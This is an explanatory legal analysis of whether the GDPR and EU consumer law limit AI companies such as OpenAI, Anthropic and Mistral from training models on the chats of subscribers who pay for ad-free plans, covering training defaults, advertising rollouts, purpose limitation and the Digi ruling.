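# Whether the GDPR limits AI training on the chats of users who pay for an ad-free service

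## Chat data, model training and the GDPR rules that apply

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The companies that make these chatbots sell monthly subscriptions, some of them ad-free, and many of these companies also train new models on what their users type. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs how companies may use information about identifiable people, and chats often contain a lot of it.

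Suppose a subscriber in the EU pays for ChatGPT Plus, sees no ads, and tells the chatbot about a chronic illness, including the symptoms, the drugs and the name of the clinic. The subscriber has never used the account setting that tells OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, not to train models on the user's chats. Sharing for training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users, according to OpenAI's help page *What if I want to keep my history on*.

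The subscriber typed all this to get an answer. May OpenAI reuse it to train a model for other users? If so, does it need the whole conversation, including the details about the clinic? What is its legal basis, given that the subscriber never consented and already pays for the service? Does it matter that the chat concerns health? If the subscriber later opts out of training, how could anyone outside the company check that this had any effect?

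### The path of a chat from prompt to model

The message travels to a data centre with the earlier part of the conversation, and the model produces its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which change only during training and not when the model answers. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) treats this first use of the chat as necessary to perform the company's contract with the user. That is hard to dispute, since nobody can answer a question without processing it.

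The chat then stays in the account until the subscriber deletes it. OpenAI keeps content on its own systems and those of its suppliers, in the United States and elsewhere. It removes a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it keeps the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. OpenAI separates chats in this way when it takes them for model improvement, so deleting a chat after that does not remove the copy it took.

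OpenAI monitors content for misuse, and its staff and contractors may open a chat to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it may use conversations its systems flag for safety review to train the models its safety team works with, and it lists this as a separate ground from the user's permission. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reported in *Position*, a critical survey of privacy in language models, that Anthropic kept flagged prompts for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven.

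OpenAI then selects chats for training. A chat is eligible if the training setting is on. If the setting is off, the chat is excluded unless the subscriber clicks thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer. In that case, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Rating one reply about dosage could therefore make everything else the subscriber wrote in that chat available for training.

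Before training, the companies strip out some personal details. Anthropic cuts the link between the chat and the user's ID, and says it filters or obfuscates sensitive data. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes Privacy Filter, a tool the company built to mask personal information in training data. OpenAI released a public version in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). That version looks for eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI says it caught 98% of such details in a standard benchmark, but warns that the tool does not anonymise text.

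The eight categories do not include diagnoses. In the subscriber's chat, the public version would probably mask a name and a phone number but leave the illness and the drugs unmasked. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own work, and its announcement does not list that version's categories, so that version may mask more.

A person or a program then has to judge whether the chatbot's answers were good. OpenAI sends selected portions of content to outside firms for annotation. Software can do much of the same work. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) uses a language model to read a user's later replies, ignore the small talk, turn the complaints into a list of instructions, and rewrite the original answer to follow them.

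Engineers use the judged material in post-training, where they adjust the weights of a model already trained on bulk text to make better answers more likely. The company tests the new model and then releases it to its users. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, so a subscriber who opts out at this point does not withdraw a chat that has already been used in training.

### What a model learns from a chat

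OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with a simple example. The model tries to complete a sentence such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first it guesses at random. Each sentence changes the model's weights slightly, and over millions of sentences "right", "around" and "back" become likely guesses.

Conversations add something that web pages mostly lack, which is a reaction. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turned this into a training method. In one of their examples a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains: "I said YES or NO only." The researchers then show the model that complaint and measure how likely it would now be to produce each token of its original reply. The training signal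 for a token is

log (probability with the complaint in view ÷ probability without it).

If the probability of a superfluous word drops in hindsight from 0.8 to 0.2, the signal is the natural logarithm of 0.2/0.8, about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely. Training makes tokens more likely if their probability rises in hindsight, and nobody has to label the data.

Kleine Buening and colleagues applied the method to about 14,000 real conversations, after excluding some 6,000 in which the user never replied to the first answer. An open model with eight billion weights rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, and it improved on the other benchmarks too. A model half that size gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9% to 46.1%) but lost about a point on hard maths and coding prompts. The conversations were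 with older OpenAI models, so chats with one company's product improved another's. The results show why a company would want the data, but this is academic work on open models and isn't evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic does in-house.

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) also point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that developers have already scraped most of the English text they can find on the web, which pushes them towards their own customers as a source. OpenAI says it trains on chats because models improve through exposure to real-world problems.

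If the subscriber wrote "I told you I can't take ibuprofen" in the chat about the illness, a model could usefully learn from it to respect limits a user has already mentioned. Knowing who is ill and where they go for treatment adds little to that lesson, but those personal details are in the same text, and a model may learn them too.

OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of their training data. King and colleagues cite research in which models memorised personal data and repeated it, sometimes after attackers had got around the safeguards. These positions are largely compatible, because a model's weights can allow it to reproduce a passage from a chat even though it holds no file containing that chat. OpenAI itself removes duplicates from its training data to reduce the risk of repetition, which implies that it sees some risk. Mireshghallah and Li think that researchers worry too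 much about the training stage. Of the 1,322 papers on AI privacy they reviewed, 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection of chats, while less than 8% dealt with other routes to exposure, such as a model's ability to infer private facts from harmless text. For the subscriber, a contractor reading the chat during rating is perhaps a more tangible risk.

### The GDPR notions that apply

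The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A rare disease, a small town and an occupation can be enough to single someone out without a name, so unlinking a chat from the user ID does not by itself take it outside the GDPR.

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are used. A processor handles data only on a controller's instructions. For OpenAI's users in the EU, the controller is OpenAI Ireland Limited in Dublin. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, applies the same distinction to AI in *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) and counts an organisation that decides to develop an AI system as a controller. When a firm buys Claude for its employees under commercial terms, the firm is the controller and Anthropic is its processor.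 When a private person buys a subscription, the AI company is the controller. Individual subscriptions therefore raise questions that an employer's contract largely settles in advance.

Article 5 of the GDPR contains the principles. Personal data must be:

- used lawfully, fairly and transparently;
- collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not reused in a way incompatible with them (purpose limitation);
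- adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs (data minimisation);
- accurate;
- kept in identifiable form no longer than necessary;
- secure.

Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2), the controller must comply with the principles in Article 5(1) and be able to demonstrate that it does. If an authority asks why OpenAI needed chats about illnesses to train a model, the company must give its reasons.

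Using personal data is lawful only if at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 applies. In its European policy, OpenAI relies on all of them except a task in the public interest. It relies on contract to answer prompts, consent to personalise ads on its cheaper plans, and legal obligation to keep billing records. It can rely on vital interests to send alerts about a teenager in danger. For training, it relies on legitimate interests, which allow a necessary use of personal data unless the person's interests or rights outweigh the interest pursued.

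Stricter rules apply to health data. Article 9 prohibits the use of data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few other matters unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interests are not among the ten. OpenAI therefore needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9 to use the passage about the illness.

A company with a valid legal basis for using personal data must still meet the GDPR's other requirements. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes a law that presumes every use of personal data to be illegal until the controller finds a sound basis for it, and whose Article 5 principles apply even after a person has consented. Even if the subscriber had explicitly agreed to training, OpenAI would still have to limit itself to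 the data that training needs. A company that used very little data, for a purpose it had announced clearly, would also break the law if it had no legal basis. Purpose limitation has its own test, in Article 6(4), of whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one.

National data protection authorities enforce these rules. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for OpenAI because the company's European base is in Dublin, though the subscriber can complain to the authority in their own country. The national authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which publishes common interpretations and settles disputes between its members. The EDPB's guidance is influential, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, makes the final decision on how to interpret the GDPR, and its interpretation binds national courts and authorities.

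### The Stanford study of privacy policies

The best survey of how common the subscriber's situation is comes from King and colleagues at Stanford University. They examined six American companies and their chatbots: Amazon (Nova), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Meta AI), Microsoft (Copilot) and OpenAI (ChatGPT). By some estimates these companies hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links to more specific policies and help pages, and opened an account with each chatbot to see what a new user would see. They collected 28 documents, at least six of them from OpenAI. They coded the texts by hand, using a scheme based mainly on California's privacy law and partly on the GDPR, and a second team member reviewed each coder's work.

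The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. Amazon's written policies didn't address this, so the researchers relied on a notice in the Nova interface that mentions improving "AI models", and their summary table marks Amazon as "not specified". They are also inconsistent about Google, marking "yes" for an opt-out in the table but reporting in the text that they found no clear way to opt out. Only Microsoft listed the identifiers it removes from chats before training. Every company that mentioned the GDPR in its policies claimed legitimate interests as its legal basis.

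The study's remark that "paying customers" have privacy by default refers to organisations on enterprise contracts, not to individuals who pay for ChatGPT Plus. Because the study examines policies, it can establish what companies reserve the right to do, but not what they do internally. The policies are still quite useful for questions about purpose and legal basis.

Defaults matter because most people don't change them, as King and colleagues stress. In a small user study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), four participants opted out of training and five kept the default, most of them without giving a reason. One of the five had said they would opt out, but left the setting on after reading its description.

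The largest change since May 2025 has come from Anthropic, which previously trained on consumer chats only with the user's explicit agreement. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* gives 8 October 2025 as the effective date of the new rules, after a short postponement. The company describes training as something users "choose to allow", but MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reports that users had to uncheck a toggle to keep their chats out. The Stanford researchers learned of the switch before publication and counted it in their total of six. Anthropic now keeps the chats of users who allow training for five years, on both paid and free consumer plans.

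OpenAI rewrote its European policy in August 2026 to allow advertising on its Free and Go plans. The training rules for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. OpenAI may still train on what they write until they opt out.

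## What a promise of no advertising covers

OpenAI tells Plus subscribers that they will see no ads. AI companies make several other promises about chats as well, and a subscriber can easily mistake one for another:

- The company shows no ads in the chatbot.
- It builds no profile of the user in order to choose ads.
- It neither gives nor sells chats to advertisers.
- It does not train models on chats.
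- It keeps no copy of a chat after the session.
- It uses chats only on a business customer's instructions.

A company can keep every advertising promise on this list and still train on every chat, because training doesn't involve advertisers. OpenAI, for example, trains on ChatGPT Plus chats unless the subscriber opts out.

One promise about advertising doesn't imply another either. A user can see ads without being profiled. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* gives the example of a European on the Free plan who asks for help choosing a mattress. An ad may appear next to the answer based on that question, the user's rough location and the type of device, but not on earlier chats. Advertisers also don't get the chats of people who see ads. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they receive only totals, such as the number of views and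 clicks.

"We never sell your chats" is therefore a fairly narrow promise, and OpenAI can make it to users of its ad-funded plans too. It also does not rule out other data flows. Under its European policy, OpenAI may learn from advertisers what a Free or Go user has bought from them. The company's American policy also allows it to share user information with marketing partners to target ads elsewhere, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). Even a Plus subscriber in Europe may get marketing from OpenAI about its own services, although the policy does not list chat content among the data used for this.

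Storage is a separate matter from ads and training. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat mode shows no ads, and OpenAI does not train on these chats, according to Solanasis' *AI Training Opt-Out Guide*. OpenAI still keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer for safety or legal reasons.

A commitment to follow a business customer's instructions rules out training for the AI company's own purposes unless the customer agrees. A processor that trained its own models on a customer's chats without instructions would be deciding the purpose itself, so it would be considered the controller for that use under Article 28(10) of the GDPR. The contract may still reserve some uses for the AI company. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Data Processing Addendum*, an analysis by a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that Mistral, a French AI company, may act as a controller even under its business terms, and advises buyers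 to get their opt-out status in writing.

### How ads came to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. Ads would appear on the Free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. The company promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would never sell users' data to advertisers, and that it would always offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid tier. That last promise does not commit OpenAI to keeping any particular tier ad-free or to any price.

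OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February. It then extended the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and later to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). On 18 August, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced that ads would come to 31 European markets, again only on the Free and Go plans. They started there on 24 August.

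OpenAI had to rewrite its European privacy policy for this. The June 2026 version listed seven purposes for using personal data, and advertising was not one of them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*. The August version describes three arrangements:

- Personalised ads, if the user consents. OpenAI may then use past chats, the user's reactions to earlier ads, and information from advertisers.
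- Generic ads, for users who do not consent. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests to choose these from the current chat, the location, the time of day and the type of device.
- No ads on the Free plan, in exchange for fewer messages and the loss of some tools, such as image generation.

Personalised ads were not available in the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland at launch. Notebookcheck pointed out that users there therefore had nothing to consent to yet.

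Go subscribers pay OpenAI but still see ads. They can't choose the no-ads arrangement, which OpenAI reserves for the Free plan. To get rid of the ads, they must either switch to the Free plan and choose that arrangement or upgrade to a more expensive plan.

None of these choices affects training, which has its own setting. A Free user who gives up image generation to avoid ads keeps the same training default, and a Go subscriber who turns training off still sees ads.

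OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, so the chat about a chronic illness would carry no ad even on the Free plan. But the European policy contains no comparable exclusion for training, and OpenAI can train on that chat if the setting is on.

### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic took the opposite course in February 2026, announcing in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude will remain ad-free. Users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers will not influence Claude's answers, and Claude will not include product placements that users did not ask for.

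Anthropic gives two main reasons for its promise. First, people tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, and the company's analysis of conversations found that an appreciable share were sensitive or deeply personal. Second, advertising would reward the company for keeping people in the chat. It would also give the company a reason to have the assistant look for a sale when a user mentions trouble sleeping, rather than just look for the cause. Anthropic accepts that ads users explicitly choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but it expects advertising incentives to spread once a company has them.

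Anthropic says it may change its current policy: "Should we need to revisit this approach, we'll be transparent about our reasons". It promises to explain any change but doesn't commit to keeping Claude free of ads for any set period.

The statement also does not mention training on chats. It says that Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, reinvests it in improving Claude, and does not want to sell users' attention or data to advertisers. This is compatible with training on the conversations of subscribers who leave the setting on. The observation that people confide in Claude is also a reason for caution about training. Anthropic's argument about incentives applies less well to training, which gives the company a reason to want informative conversations but no reason to steer a user who can't sleep towards buying a mattress.

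### Ads and training, plan by plan

Mistral's pages are inconsistent about its training defaults. Its chatbot, Vibe, was called Le Chat until this year. The Decoder's *Mistral rebrands Le Chat as Vibe* lists four plans, including Pro at €14.99 a month and Team at €24.99 per user, both before tax. Mistral AI's *Privacy*, a page in its technical documentation, stated in May 2026 that the company did not train on Pro, Team or Enterprise conversations by default.

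For Pro, the contract contradicts this. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026), in effect from 7 April, allow training on the chats of Free, Pro and Student users who have not opted out. Mistral AI's newest help page, *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?*, describes training as the default on Vibe, with only Enterprise exempt. The contract defines what Mistral may do, and the later page confirms it, so training on Pro chats is on by default.

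The default training setting for Team is less clear. In July, Mistral AI's *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used* still listed Team among the plans with training off. But the business contract, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*, already permitted training on Team chats in May unless the customer had opted out, and the help page from November no longer exempts Team. Training is probably on by default, but a firm on this plan should check its own settings.

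Mistral has made no promise about ads comparable to Anthropic's. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) listed no advertising purpose and stated that the company did no profiling. OpenAI's European policy didn't list one in June 2026 either, but ads arrived in Europe two months later.

Google has made no lasting promise either. In December 2025 its vice-president for global ads, Dan Taylor, said the Gemini app had no ads and that Google had no current plans to change this. The table's entry for Gemini's training default comes from the Stanford study by King and colleagues, so it is older than the other entries.

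| Company | Plan | Ads in the chatbot | Training on chats by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Free | Yes, unless the user accepts tighter limits | On |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Go | Yes | On |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Plus | No | On |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Pro | No | On |
| OpenAI | Business, Enterprise, Edu | No | Off |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro, Max | No | On, unless the user switches the toggle off |
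| Anthropic | Claude Team, Enterprise | No | Off |
| Google | Gemini, consumer accounts | None as of December 2025 | On as of May 2025 |
| Mistral | Vibe Free, Pro, Student | No advertising purpose in the 2025 policy | On |
| Mistral | Vibe Team | As above | On |
| Mistral | Vibe Enterprise | As above | Off |

All four companies train on ordinary consumers' chats by default, with or without ads. Training is off by default for organisations, but at Mistral only for those on the most expensive plan. Even after a user opts out, a chat can be used for training if the user gives a rating or if one of a few other exceptions applies.

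Business commitments can change too. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Privacy Policy* (2026) reports that on 27 July Mistral deleted a sentence from its privacy policy that excluded Enterprise chats and chats sent through its paid API (the interface through which other software uses a model) from training. The deletion does not prove that Mistral began training on these chats, and the help page still lists training as off by default for Enterprise. But a customer who relied on the deleted sentence must now find that commitment elsewhere.

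### The legal force of the promise

If OpenAI put ads into Plus without warning, a subscriber in the EU would probably have a contract claim. Directive 2019/770, which governs consumer contracts for digital content and services, requires a service to match its description in the contract and have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect. Those expectations depend partly on the company's public statements, including its advertising, so a sentence on a help page can matter even if the terms of use don't repeat it.

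The company can avoid this if it shows that it had corrected the statement before the sale, that it neither knew nor could reasonably have known of it, or that the statement could not have influenced the purchase. Otherwise, the consumer can demand that the company fix the service. If that fails, the consumer can claim a price reduction or, if the defect is serious enough, end the contract.

Subscribers have less protection against a change that the company announces properly. Article 19 of the directive lets a supplier change a continuing service if the contract permits this for a valid reason, the change costs the consumer nothing extra, and the supplier informs the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the supplier offers to keep the old version available. A subscriber whose plan gained ads this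 way might have no remedy except to cancel. This could apply to Anthropic's subscribers, since the company has said it may revisit its choice.

A promise that covers only ads would give a subscriber a weak basis for challenging training under contract law, since the company has kept it. Under the directive's preamble, however, a breach of the GDPR, including its data minimisation principle, can in some circumstances also make the service defective under the contract. To rely on this, the subscriber would first have to show that the training was unlawful.

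Mistral's customers have a further argument, because its EEA consumer terms guarantee that its products will conform "in all material respects" to the documentation it publishes. A Pro subscriber who read in May that Mistral did not train on Pro chats by default could invoke that guarantee. Mistral would reply that the same terms expressly allow training on Pro chats, and that a specific clause takes precedence over a general guarantee. The subscriber could answer that EU law on unfair contract terms resolves doubts about a written term in the consumer's favour. I think many consumer lawyers would call the subscriber's case respectable but not certain to succeed.

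The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) covers how companies present their products. A factually correct statement can still be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a decision about the product. Leaving out important information can also be misleading. National consumer authorities enforce these rules, and since 2022 consumers harmed by a breach have had a right to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction. The directive suits a complaint about training better than contract law does, because the complaint would be that "ad-free" gave a false impression even though the service carried no ads.

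The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label their ads and forbids them to target ads by profiling people on sensitive data such as health. These duties apply to advertising, so they do not protect an ad-free subscriber's chats from being used to train AI.

The GDPR applies whatever the company has promised about ads. Under Article 13, a company that collects chats from users must tell them its purposes and the legal basis for each. OpenAI names legitimate interests as its basis for training. Article 12 requires clear and plain language. Under Article 21(4), the company must also draw users' attention to their right to object, clearly and separately from other information, by the time of its first communication with them. The GDPR also requires fairness, which the EDPB interprets, in its guidelines on data protection by design, as ruling out uses of data that are unexpected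 or misleading for the person concerned. A company could therefore mention training in its privacy policy and still act unfairly if its sales pages led subscribers to expect something else.

### Whether "ad-free" suggests "not used"

Much depends on what a reasonable buyer takes "ad-free" to mean. Advertising is the best-known reason online companies collect personal data, so someone who pays to remove the ads may well believe the company no longer has a use for the data. An opt-out guide by keyboardmonkey (2026) warns readers that an individual "Pro" or "Plus" subscription does not protect their chats from training. The warning suggests that keyboardmonkey expected some readers to think it does, though it doesn't show how many do.

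The companies' own language encourages this belief. OpenAI presents its advertising principles under headings such as "Conversation privacy" and tells users that they control how their data is used. Anthropic compares Claude to a notebook and a clean chalkboard to describe the absence of ads, but people also expect a notebook's manufacturer not to collect the pages.

Italy has a precedent for treating such an impression as misleading. In 2018 the Italian competition authority fined Facebook for stressing that its service was free without telling people clearly enough at sign-up that it would use their data commercially. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, upheld that finding in 2021.

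The companies have good replies. In ordinary use, "ad-free" means only that a service has no ads. Subscribers to an ad-free video service don't usually conclude that it has stopped recording what they watch. Facebook's "free" arguably misdescribed the bargain, whereas a Plus subscriber gets the ad-free service that OpenAI promised. OpenAI's promise to keep chats "private from advertisers" is also limited to advertisers. Both companies disclose training, OpenAI in its policy and settings and Anthropic in the notice it showed to existing users in 2025.

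EU law measures these impressions against an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This consumer might be expected to check the privacy settings of a service that handles intimate conversations. But the Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions, which helps the case of a subscriber who never questioned a default setting.

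A complainant would also have to show that the impression was likely to affect a decision. The companies could argue that a better-informed buyer would have bought the same plan and switched training off, at no cost. That argument is strong against a claim to recover the subscription price but weaker as a defence of training by default, because the companies would be conceding that the buyer would have made a different choice about training.

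The word "ad-free" alone probably does not promise that a company will not train on chats. A complaint is more likely to succeed if the sales page also gives broad assurances of privacy and the buyer reaches the payment screen without learning about training. The outcome would depend on which screens the buyer saw and on evidence of how ordinary buyers understood them.

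## Purpose limitation: when training is a new purpose

Even if the term "ad-free" doesn't rule out training, a subscriber can still ask why the company collected the chat. Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company must have specified, explicit and legitimate purposes when it collects data, and must not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

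By the time the subscriber types the message about the illness, the company must have decided what it will use the message for and stated this clearly. The ban on incompatible use covers everything the company does with the message after that, but it allows new uses that are close enough to the original ones.

### What makes a purpose specific

In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, the body of national data protection authorities that preceded the EDPB, published an analysis of the purpose limitation rule. It was interpreting the 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced, but the wording of the rule has barely changed, and the EDPS still cited the analysis in 2025.

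The Working Party said a purpose must be detailed enough to show which uses it does and does not cover. Phrases such as "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" are usually too vague unless the company adds detail.

"Improving our services" has the same defect, because it could describe repairing a crash, training the company's next model or building a tool that picks ads. In *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, the French data protection authority, CNIL, distinguishes a purpose, which is the specific reason for using the data, from an interest, which is the broader benefit the company hopes to gain. Training a language model to answer medical questions more carefully is a purpose for using a particular chat, while a better service is an interest.

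The Working Party thought that a detailed, legalistic notice could be worse than a short one, and recommended a brief statement with a link to the details. The company's staff, the authorities and the users all need to understand the purpose in the same way.

It also interpreted "legitimate" broadly, requiring a purpose to comply with other laws, including contract and consumer law. On that view, a sales page that misled buyers about training could put the company in breach of both consumer law and the GDPR.

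### How precisely a company can describe a general-purpose model

People use the same chatbot to translate letters, write code and talk about a divorce. Its developer can't list every use in advance, so it is unclear how specific the stated purpose can be.

CNIL asks that a description of the training purpose state the type of system and the capabilities the developer can reasonably foresee. It accepts "development of a large language model" if the company adds that the model will answer questions, write and translate text, summarise, classify and so on. It rejects "development of a generative AI model", which mentions no capabilities. As good practice, it also recommends naming the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and any functions the developer has excluded by design.

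In *AI system development* (2026), CNIL says that the duty to state a purpose must adapt to AI but still applies. This answers some developers' objection that they cannot state a purpose honestly because models acquire abilities nobody planned. CNIL gives "the development and improvement of an AI system" as an example of a purpose that is too broad.

The EDPS wants a separate purpose for each stage of a model's life. In its example, an organisation trains a language model on public text, fine-tunes it on old recruitment files to screen CVs, and then gives it to the personnel department. Each step uses different data and creates different risks. The EDPS concedes that a purpose is harder to define during development than later, but expects developers to consider likely uses from the start. Its guidance is for the EU's own institutions, which follow a parallel regulation, so it may be persuasive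 for a company like OpenAI but does not bind it.

CIPL (2024), a business-backed think tank, argued for more flexibility, telling CNIL in a consultation that regulators must adapt their interpretation of the GDPR's principles as technology changes. The point was general, but it applies to purpose limitation too. A cautious developer will list every capability it can think of, so the list will exclude very little. CNIL's own model wording is open to this criticism, since it covers most of what people do with a chatbot and ends in "etc."

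Privacy policies often don't state purposes specifically enough. Anthropic's policy of March 2024 listed "To improve the Services and conduct research" as one purpose, the kind of phrase the Working Party considered too vague. Another was "To de-identify it and train our AI models", which discloses the training but not the type of model or its capabilities. Anthropic could answer that Claude users know what kind of model it makes. The Working Party accepted that context can sometimes supply what a text leaves out, so this answer is reasonable for a chatbot model, but it would be weak if Anthropic trained something users had no reason to expect.

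### Whether declaring training at sign-up is enough

The companies have an argument that would leave purpose limitation with little to do:

1. The rule holds a company to the purposes it declared when it collected the data.
2. AI companies now declare training when people sign up.
3. The rule therefore restricts only companies that change course or declare their purposes too vaguely.

A company may collect a chat both to answer it and to train on it. If it properly declared both purposes, it generally need not show that one is compatible with the other. In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), usually called *Digi*, the Court of Justice held that the question of compatibility arises only if the later purpose differs from the original one. CNIL, the French data protection authority, likewise requires no compatibility test if the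 company foresaw the reuse and told people about it.

But a declaration isn't conclusive. The Working Party called it the main indication of a company's purpose, but not "an absolute reference". If a notice is misleading, or contradicts other statements or the company's practice, an authority has to work out the real purpose from the facts and from what users could reasonably expect. *Digi* is consistent with this, because the Court left the national court to determine the purposes in light of all the circumstances.

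The second premise is true of OpenAI, whose European policy names training and its legal basis. It is less clearly true of Mistral, whose documentation and contract contradicted each other in May 2026 about training on Pro chats. A subscriber who relied on the documentation could argue that Mistral had not made training an explicit purpose. The premise also does not account for people who never signed up. If a subscriber asks how to care for a mother with dementia, the chat contains the mother's health data, and she has probably never seen the company's policy.

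If a company clearly announces from the first day that it will train on chats, and does not change its plans, purpose limitation alone gives a subscriber little ground to object. The subscriber would do better to question the company's legal basis or the amount of data it uses.

Few AI companies have kept their policies that consistent, though. Anthropic reversed its training default in 2025, and OpenAI introduced ads in 2026. A new policy does not change the purposes for which a company collected older chats. A company with several years of chats may therefore hold them under different promises, and it has to track which promises apply to each chat.

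### The five factors of the compatibility test

If the purpose is new, Article 6(4) offers two ways to avoid the compatibility test. The person can consent to the new use, or an EU or national law can permit it in order to protect an important public interest. Otherwise the company must weigh five factors:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
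- the nature of the data, in particular whether they are sensitive;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

A new legal basis does not replace this test. The European Commission's original draft of the GDPR would have let a company use data for an incompatible purpose on almost any new legal basis, including a change in the terms of a contract. The Working Party objected that this would make the rule meaningless, and the final text omits the provision.

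Suppose a chatbot company collected a user's chat about an illness only to answer it, and now wants to train on it. The two purposes are related if the training improves the same chatbot, but less closely if the company is training a model for another product.

The context favours the subscriber. The Working Party thought that people expect stricter confidentiality from some services, such as email, diaries and e-readers with a note-taking function. A chatbot to which people describe their symptoms is at least as personal as an e-reader. The Working Party also asked how easily a customer could switch providers. Chatbot users can do so fairly easily, but it may not help much because the big companies all train on consumer chats by default.

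The nature of the data also counts against the company, because the more sensitive the data are, the fewer new uses are compatible. The likely consequences for the subscriber are harder to assess. Training does not normally lead to a decision about the subscriber, and it may produce a better chatbot. But a contractor might read the chat, or a model might reproduce part of it. The Working Party also counted the distress people feel when they lose control of personal information as a consequence.

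Safeguards can make up for weaknesses on other factors in the compatibility test. The company could remove identifying details, tell users about the new purpose and let them refuse before training begins. Article 13(3) requires it to tell them in any case.

The GDPR doesn't set weights for these factors. Some uses are clearly incompatible, such as the Working Party's example of an employer that makes drivers take a breath test for alcohol and secretly uses the results to check whether they arrived on time. Training without warning on the chat about the illness would probably be incompatible too. Training on a question about spreadsheet formulas, after removing identifiers and giving users a chance to refuse, could well be compatible. A company that relies on compatibility therefore needs a way to tell these two kinds of chat apart.

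### The *Digi* ruling and its limits

Digi is a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a server failure in April 2018, it copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct errors. It then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to data on about 322,000 people and alerted the company. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000.

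The Court of Justice ruled that copying data into a new database counts as further processing, whatever the purpose. A company that copies chats into a training set is therefore processing them further. The Court explained that the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the later use, and that the later use must also respect customers' legitimate expectations.

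Digi's tests had such a link, because errors in the customer database could disrupt the service that customers had paid for. The Court saw no sign that the data were sensitive or that the tests harmed anyone, though it left the national court to check this. But it ruled that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections required.

According to Halász in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Budapest court found in 2023 that the reuse was compatible with the original purpose and annulled that part of the decision. The authority then fined Digi again, for keeping the data too long and for poor security. The new fine was 80 million forints, most of the original amount.

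According to Halász, the Budapest court also thought that meeting even one of the five factors may be enough. AI companies would welcome that rule, since most could point to at least one safeguard. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's instruction to consider all five factors and the circumstances of the case. The Budapest court's view also does not bind courts in other countries.

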